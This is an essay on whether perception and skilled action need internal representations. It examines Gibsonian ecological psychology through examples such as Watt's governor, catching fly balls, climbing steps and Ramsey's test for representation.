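Chemero, the best-known opponent of representations among Gibson's followers, is more cautious. His *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009) proposes that we describe cognition in terms of how an agent and its environment change together, instead of computation and representation. But he also criticizes what he calls Hegelian arguments, which conclude without empirical evidence that some scientific approach is bound to fail. An attempt to prove that psychology can't need representations would be such an argument, so Chemero's case depends on how much his own approach explains.

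Wilson and Golonka (2013) say in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* that when cognitive psychology began, research suggested that perception gives the brain only poor and uncertain access to the world. The brain therefore seemed to need a large store of knowledge to make up for what the senses left out. They argue that Gibson's work showed our perceptual access to be very good, and that once we accept this, we no longer need to posit internal concepts and stored knowledge.

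One of their examples is a group of small robots whose only rule was to turn away from any obstacle they detected. The builders switched off the front sensor, so a robot that met a block head-on pushed it along until something at the side made the robot turn, leaving the block there. Scattered blocks ended up in heaps. Nothing inside the robots represented a heap or a tidy floor, though someone watching might have thought they were tidying up.

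The robots show that behaviour can look much more intelligent than the mechanisms that produce it. They don't support Wilson and Golonka's stronger claim that replacing representations is "inevitable" once we allow the body and the environment a part in cognition, because an agent could use representations as well. Wilson and Golonka accept that some tasks will need internal control structures, though they deny that these contain explicit knowledge.

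### Why psychologists posited representations

Psychologists probably did not posit representations mainly to explain perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* lists early or influential theories that treated the mind as a computer, and they concern language, attention, problem solving and memory as well as perception. Wilson and Golonka's own classic example is Noam Chomsky's attack on the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's account of language. Chomsky thought that the sentences a child hears don't contain enough information to fix the grammar of the language. Better perception would not help, because even a child with perfect hearing would hear only a small sample of the sentences the grammar allows. Similarly, a chess player considers positions that aren't on the board, however clearly they see it.

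The claim is much more plausible for vision, where theorists posited background knowledge because a single image is ambiguous. If Warren is right that the light is unambiguous in an animal's normal surroundings, this reason becomes much weaker. That would not affect the reasons to do with grammar, chess and memory.

### How pickup is done

In *Against Direct Perception*, Ullman (1980) criticized the idea that pickup needs no representational mechanism. He contrasted Gibson's theory with the view that mental processes are computations on internal representations. He took "direct" to mean that we can't break pickup down into simpler psychological steps, and objected that this leaves unexplained how anything picks up an invariant.

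An earlier result of Ullman's shows why he cared about this. He had proved that three views of four points on a rigid object fix its shape, apart from a mirror reflection, if the points don't all lie in one plane. A Gibsonian can welcome the proof, because it means changing light can specify the shape of a rigid thing. But the proof doesn't explain how a visual system gets from the views to the shape.

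Gibson's followers replied that he never denied that pickup has parts. He described the eyes, head and body adjusting to one another as an animal explores. That deals with Ullman's definition of "direct", but it leaves out what the nervous system does. In the case of the step, something in the person has to respond the same way when both angles at the eye change but the ratio of their tangents stays constant, and differently when only one angle changes. The obvious design would register each angle and then combine the two, so some internal states would stand for angles.

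Other designs are possible. In 1977 the psychologist Sverker Runeson pointed to the polar planimeter, an instrument for measuring areas on maps. It has two hinged arms and a small wheel. The user pins one end to the paper and traces an outline, such as a lake's, with the other, while the wheel partly rolls and partly slides. When the tracing end returns to its starting point, the area is the length of the tracing arm multiplied by the net distance the wheel has rolled. If the arm is 15 cm long and the wheel has rolled 4 cm, the area on the paper is 60 square centimetres. No part of the instrument measures the lake's length or breadth, and the wheel's reading halfway round is not the area of any region the user wants to measure.

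So an account of pickup can describe the mechanism in detail without mentioning internal states that stand for simpler properties. Whether the human visual system resembles a planimeter is a question for neuroscience, where the Gibsonian position looks weaker. In *Gibson and Gestalt*, Hatfield examines neuroscientists' accounts of the mechanisms of pickup and concludes that it is useful to describe these mechanisms as containing representations. These representations are not like sentences, and they belong to parts of the visual system, so the person need not think or know anything about them. It may be that pickup can happen without representations but that ours involves them.

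### A steam engine that keeps its speed

Tim van Gelder (1995) proposed that the mind is more like the governor on James Watt's steam engines than like a computer. An engine's flywheel speeds up when the machines it drives do less work, and Watt used the governor to keep its speed steady. A computer could do this job by measuring the flywheel's speed, comparing it with the desired speed, measuring the steam pressure, calculating a new valve setting, adjusting the valve and starting again.

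Watt's solution has none of these steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows. When it turns too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the angle *θ* between each arm and the spindle is given by

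cos *θ* = *g* / (*l ω*²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arm and *ω* the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and about 57 degrees at 6.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms on Watt's governor represents the speed of the engine, but Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers that it does. Van Gelder argued that engineers explain the governor without talking about representations. Bechtel replies that they do talk about them, in different words, when they say that the valve closes *because* the arms have risen and that the arms have risen *because* the wheel is turning faster. Watt needed the arms because the speed of a wheel can't move a valve directly.

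Van Gelder also argued that correlation is not enough for representation, and that the angle doesn't even correlate well with the speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough. He thinks the angle represents the speed because the valve uses it, and that a lagging angle merely misrepresents the speed a little.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that the governor's wheel and arms continually determine each other, a relation too subtle to be described as one thing standing for another. Bechtel replies that one thing can stand in for another and also affect it. This is surely right, since a helmsman's estimate of a ship's heading affects the heading.

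Bechtel has the stronger case in these exchanges, but his standard for representation is low. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, suggests that Bechtel and van Gelder mean different things by the word. If a state represents whatever causes it, as long as a later process uses that state, then the float in a toilet cistern represents the water level. Calling the float a representation does no harm, but Gibson had no reason to deny that brains contain representations in this sense.

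In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000), Chemero separated the claim that minds contain no representations from the claim that our best explanations need not refer to any, and thought the second easier to defend. The governor also illustrates this difference, since equations for the wheel and arms let us predict everything it does, and calling the arm angle a representation adds no prediction. Favela and Chemero (2019) make a similarly limited claim when they deny that animals *need* representations and inferences to cope with the world.

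Explaining how someone climbs a step without mentioning representations gives us reason to stop believing in them only if explaining perception was our only reason to believe in them. Chemists stopped believing in phlogiston once they could explain burning without it, because explaining burning was the only reason they had to believe in it. If we have other reasons to believe in representations, the explanation tells us little about whether the climber has them, just as explaining why a car stops when the driver brakes tells us little about whether it has a radio.

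### Running to catch a ball

A fielder who reaches the place where a baseball comes down seems to need a forecast of its path. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed how to do without one. Suppose that the ball starts at eye height with a horizontal speed *v*, that it stays in the air for *T* seconds, and that we can ignore air resistance. After *t* seconds it is *gt*(*T* − *t*)/2 above eye height. A fielder who is standing where it will land is still *v*(*T* − *t*) away from it horizontally. Dividing one by the other gives the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up:

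tan *γ* = *gt* / (2*v*).

The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate only for a fielder in the right place. The table gives its value for a ball that lands 60 m away after 4 seconds, with *g* rounded to 10.

| Seconds after the hit | Fielder at 60 m | Fielder at 70 m | Fielder at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

At 70 m the rise slows down, so the fielder should run in. At 50 m it speeds up, so the fielder should run back. A fielder who runs so that the tangent rises at a constant rate will get to where the ball lands, without knowing how hard the batter hit it or how strong gravity is. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

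Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010) describes a test in which Warren and his colleagues had eight baseball players and four softball players chase virtual balls while wearing headsets. The researchers changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, so a forecast from its earlier path would have sent the players to the wrong place. The players moved as the optical strategy predicted. The Los Angeles Times' *Mystified by the ability to catch a fly ball* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this coupling of vision to movement works "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory".

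Zhao and Warren (2015) then reviewed research on walking, steering, catching and reaching. *Humans Use Predictive Gaze Strategies to Target Waypoints for Steering* describes the three positions they compared: current visual information controls action, an internal model of the world does, or both do. Zhao and Warren concluded that current information, rather than an internal model, normally controls action, and that people fall back on rougher strategies, such as remembering where something was, when they can't see it.

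A recent experiment makes the fielder a less secure example. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) tested 12 people in virtual reality with balls that came from 40 m away and landed 3 m from where the person stood. On some trials gravity was 10% stronger or weaker than on Earth. In their model, the fielder estimates the ball's flight time from its apparent size, how fast it rises in view, its real size, and gravity. A ball that stays up for 3.5 seconds in the stronger gravity must be launched 10% faster than usual, so a person who assumes ordinary gravity should at first expect it to stay up for 3.85 seconds. Strategies that use only optical patterns would produce different running paths. The participants' paths and timing fitted the model in which fielders assume Earth's gravity.

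The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it would be back at eye height. Zhao and Warren would expect people to rely on something other than current vision once the ball was gone. But Aguado and López-Moliner's analysis of the running paths covers the time before the ball vanished, so its disappearance doesn't explain why the paths fitted their model.

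A better reply for Gibsonians is that people may be tuned to ordinary gravity, as a pendulum clock is, without representing it. This is plausible if the tuning affects only catching, but less plausible if people use the same value of gravity for other things, such as judging how long a dropped cup will take to hit the floor.

The behaviour may also fit more than one kind of explanation. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a 2025 review, describes a model of catching as optimal control, in which the fielder chooses the best movements given noisy vision and limited time. Rules like Chapman's can turn out to be the best solution in such a model. A fielder whose movements fit Chapman's rule might therefore be using only that rule, or might be calculating the best movements and arriving at the same ones.

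Many theorists have concluded that the brain must use an internal model to predict where the hand is now, because nerves are slow. By the time a signal from the eye reaches the arm, the hand has moved, and corrections based on old information can make it swing back and forth around its target. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, showed that simulated reaches stay stable despite such delays if the system uses information about the time left until contact instead of the distance. The delays therefore don't prove that the brain uses internal models, though it may still use them.

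Chapman's strategy guides a fielder towards a ball, but it doesn't explain how the fielder perceives whether they can reach it, which they may want to know before running hard. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tested an extension of the strategy, on which a ball is uncatchable if running at top speed isn't enough to keep the tangent rising steadily. They found that people's judgements of whether they could catch a ball don't work that way. So the most successful explanation of skilled action without an internal model doesn't explain how people perceive that something is catchable. It gives much stronger support to the idea that pickup can guide movement than to the idea that pickup explains how we perceive affordances.

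### Ramsey's test

The philosopher William Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, wanted a way to tell when a state inside a system really works as a representation. He thinks that a brain state is a representation only if its job resembles that of the ordinary things we call representations, such as maps. In a review of the book, Tonneau repeats its comparison with a biologist who says that an organ contains a pump, but explains that the pump only absorbs a chemical, which makes it a sponge.

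Ramsey accepts a state as a representation when it belongs to a model that the system uses in place of the real thing, as when a rat finds its way with an internal map whose parts correspond to the parts of the maze. Being a reliable link in a chain of causes is not enough. A gun's firing pin is designed to move and fire the gun when someone pulls the trigger, but it doesn't represent the trigger. Nor is it enough that a system behaves in a certain way when conditions are right, or a vase would represent the fact that it breaks when hit. By Ramsey's test, the arms of Watt's governor are probably closer to a firing pin than to a map.

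A case closer to stairs is Ines, whose legs are 75 cm long and whose eyes are 150 cm above the ground. Her brain might store the ratio of her leg length to her eye height, 0.5, only in the sense that years of climbing have changed a connection in her visual system so that she steps onto things up to 0.44 of her eye height and no higher. Since she can climb steps up to 0.88 of her leg length, an experimenter could recover the ratio by dividing 0.44 by 0.88. But if nothing in Ines uses the ratio itself, it fails Ramsey's test, because the connection only links light to leg movements, as the firing pin links the trigger to the shot.

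Her brain might instead keep the value 0.5 separately, multiplying it by 0.88 for steps and by 0.9 for seats. The stored value would then be closer to a stand-in for her legs. But this design would mislead her when she stands on 10 cm blocks. Her legs are then in effect 85 cm long and her eyes 160 cm high, so the correct ratio is 0.53. With this value, she would accept steps of up to 75 cm, although she can still climb only 66 cm. The old ratio would lead to a smaller error, with a limit of about 70 cm. Mark's participants became accurate on blocks without practising, so they can't have been using only a ratio of leg length to eye height.

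A model that represented the parts of the leg separately would avoid this mistake. Warren's formula (whole leg plus upper leg minus lower leg) gives Ines a limit of 75 + 33 − 42 = 66 cm. The blocks add 10 cm to both the whole leg and the lower leg, so her limit is still 85 + 33 − 52 = 66 cm. If her brain kept these three lengths, corrected two of them when she stepped onto the blocks, and in effect folded the model leg to find out what the real one could do, the model would easily pass Ramsey's test. Nobody has shown that brains do this. Fruit flies have a lasting memory of their body size, but it may be no more than a setting, and here too researchers would have to find out whether anything uses the memory as a stand-in for the body.

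Alex Morgan (2014) argued that Ramsey's test doesn't separate maps from simple detectors as cleanly as Ramsey thinks. The mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature, so it too has a structure that matches what it measures. Tonneau thinks that the test should exclude even Ramsey's maps. Driftwood that happens to lie in the shape of a map becomes a map only when somebody uses it to find their way, and there is nobody inside the head to use a brain state like that.

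Tonneau's objection is too strong. A self-driving car can plan a route on a stored map and then follow it, and the map is wrong when someone has closed a road, though nobody is inside the car's computer to read the map. The car uses its map much as people use theirs. The open question for climbing is whether anything in the brain is used in this way when a person looks at a step, and with Ramsey's test we at least know what to look for.

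### Content without vehicles, vehicles without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject representations for a different reason from Gibson's. Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja (2019), in *Ecological psychology is radical enough*, explain this view, called radical enactivism, before defending Gibson against it. Hutto and Myin say a state has content only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate, about something else. They think basic forms of cognition, including perception, have no content. They accept that complicated things happen in the brain when a person looks at a step, but deny that any of these things is accurate or inaccurate about the step.

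Hutto and Myin's main argument is what they call the Hard Problem of Content. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the age of the tree, so the rings carry information about its age. But the rings aren't claims. If a tree grew two rings in one year, only an observer who inferred its age from the rings would be mistaken. Hutto and Myin think this kind of variation is the only kind of information natural science has explained, and that nobody has explained how content could arise from it.

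Hutto and Myin also accuse Gibson's followers of bringing in content without acknowledging it. Gibsonians say that light contains *information*, which *specifies* the environment and is *meaningful*. Myin complains that they keep "content-carrying vehicles, locating these in the outside world instead of the head". He would appeal to an organism's history instead of specification. A person who has often climbed steps has become sensitive to certain patterns in the light, and we don't need to add that the patterns carry content about steps. Other critics, van Dijk and colleagues, propose that patterns in the light are not about anything until an animal uses them.

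Segundo-Ortin and his colleagues reply that Gibsonians use "specifies" and "meaningful" in a non-linguistic sense. In their view, "specifies" refers to a lawful relation between the environment, the pattern in the light and perception, in which each varies with the others. "Meaningful" means that the pattern gives an animal the opportunity to do something, as a step has meaning for someone who can climb it. Information in Gibson's sense also depends on the organism, because a step's height as a fraction of the observer's eye height isn't a fact about the step alone.

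The horizon ratio supports this reply. A box on a string can produce the same two angles at the eye as a step on the ground, and neither pattern of light is more accurate than the other. The formula describes how the angles vary with the height of the step and of the eye, just as one could describe how tree rings vary with age. Myin's emphasis on history is also less of a correction than it seems, since Gibsonians already say that people learn from experience to match the ratio to their own legs, which they call calibration.

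But with this reply, Gibsonians still have trouble explaining errors, such as trusting a rotten step, and so do radical enactivists. Hutto and Myin can attribute the mistake to the person's beliefs, since they allow that people acquire states with content by learning a language and taking part in shared practices. Infants who step off a platform have no such beliefs, so radical enactivists would have to say that the infants' behaviour fails even though they aren't wrong about anything.

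Hutto and Myin thus reject content but can accept as much inner machinery as neuroscientists posit. Someone who rejects only vehicles can still say that a person sees the step as climbable and may be wrong about it.

Some of Gibson's followers now accept inner representations. *Can Information Be Naturalised* (2016) quotes a paper in which Golonka and Wilson write, "We will agree that cognition requires representations", three years after they had argued that the need for them goes away. They had come to think that the patterns Gibson called information, and the neural activity these produce, do what a representation should do. Hatfield had suggested a similar compromise in *Gibsonian representations and connectionist symbol-processing*, arguing that Gibson's followers can accept representations that merely stand for things, since they objected to a language of thought. On this view, the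 argument against vehicles fails because opponents of vehicles, too, require little for something to count as one.

### Burge's appeal to the science of perception

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that philosophers aren't free to decide whether perception is representational, because the science of perception already describes it that way. Much of that science is about constancies. A plate seen at an angle still looks round, although its image in the eye is an ellipse, and a friend who walks away doesn't seem to shrink. Psychologists explain how the visual system uses changing stimulation to arrive at a stable state that attributes a shape or size to the object. They explain illusions by describing how the same process produces an inaccurate state.

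Burge doesn't count every sensitivity to the environment as representation. If a bacterium swims towards light, he would call this sensory registration, not perception, because the bacterium doesn't distinguish what is out there from its effect on the bacterium. He also insists that accuracy is different from usefulness. A rabbit that runs from every shadow may live longer despite being wrong nearly every time. If he is right, showing that digging was sensible would not allow Turvey and his colleagues to conclude that their sharks made no mistake.

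Steps are a difficult case for Burge because Gibson had his own explanation of constancy. A step looks the same height as someone walks towards it, and Gibson would say that the visual system doesn't produce this stability, because the horizon ratio is already constant in the light. Burge can answer with the example of a hanging box, which from a fixed position may look like a larger step standing further away. To explain this, a psychologist has to say how large and how far away the box looks, both of which can be wrong. Even Warren, a follower of Gibson, does the same when he reports that electric fish misjudge the distance of metal spheres.

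This is good evidence that psychologists find it hard to describe perception without talking about accuracy, but weaker evidence for representational vehicles. Saying that a person sees a box as half an eye height tall describes the person and leaves open whether some pattern of neural activity has the job of carrying that content. Scientists' own words are also an uncertain guide, as with Ramsey's imaginary biologist, who sincerely called the sponge a pump. Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers about when brain activity counts as representing something. They found considerable uncertainty and a preference for describing the activity in terms of what causes it.

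Hutto and Myin would add that Burge hasn't explained where content comes from. Burge thinks a successful science doesn't have to define its basic ideas in another science's terms. Biologists explained a great deal about heredity with genes before anyone knew what genes were made of, so the Hard Problem of Content is not by itself a reason to stop talking about content. But biologists did later discover that genes are made of DNA, so the comparison is weaker if no one ever explains where content comes from.

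### From perceiving a step to thinking about one

Even if pickup explained all perception of affordances, concluding that there is little reason to posit vehicles *at all* would still require an argument about the rest of the mind. Chemero's proposal covers all of cognition, and Wilson and Golonka begin to address language. Wilson and Golonka suggest that psychologists analyse each task separately, list what the body and the surroundings contribute, and posit something more complex inside the head only when these don't explain how the task is done.

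*Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a commentary on the book by two psychologists sympathetic to it, explains that theorists usually expect a representation to be able to do its job, at least sometimes, when the thing it represents is not affecting the system. On this definition, a frog that follows a fly only while it can see the fly is not representing it, but the frog may be representing the fly if it still keeps track of it after the fly has gone behind a leaf. *A moving observer in a three-dimensional world* grants that Gibson identified patterns that guide action without any three-dimensional model, but treats it as evident that animals use representations when they fetch things that are out of view. It adds that the form of these representations is not yet clear.

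Remembering a climbing route is a case of this kind, and so is designing a staircase. An architect choosing the riser height for an unbuilt house has no light from the stairs to pick up, and may never have met the people who will climb them. She usually works with a drawing, which is a vehicle by anyone's standard because it is made of ink, has content and can be wrong. Gibsonians can say that she perceives the drawing and responds to it as she would to anything else in front of her. But she might also realise on the bus home, with the drawing still on her desk, that the risers will be too high for the owner's elderly mother. To show that there is little reason to posit vehicles, someone would have to explain how she can do this without anything in her head that stands in for the staircase.
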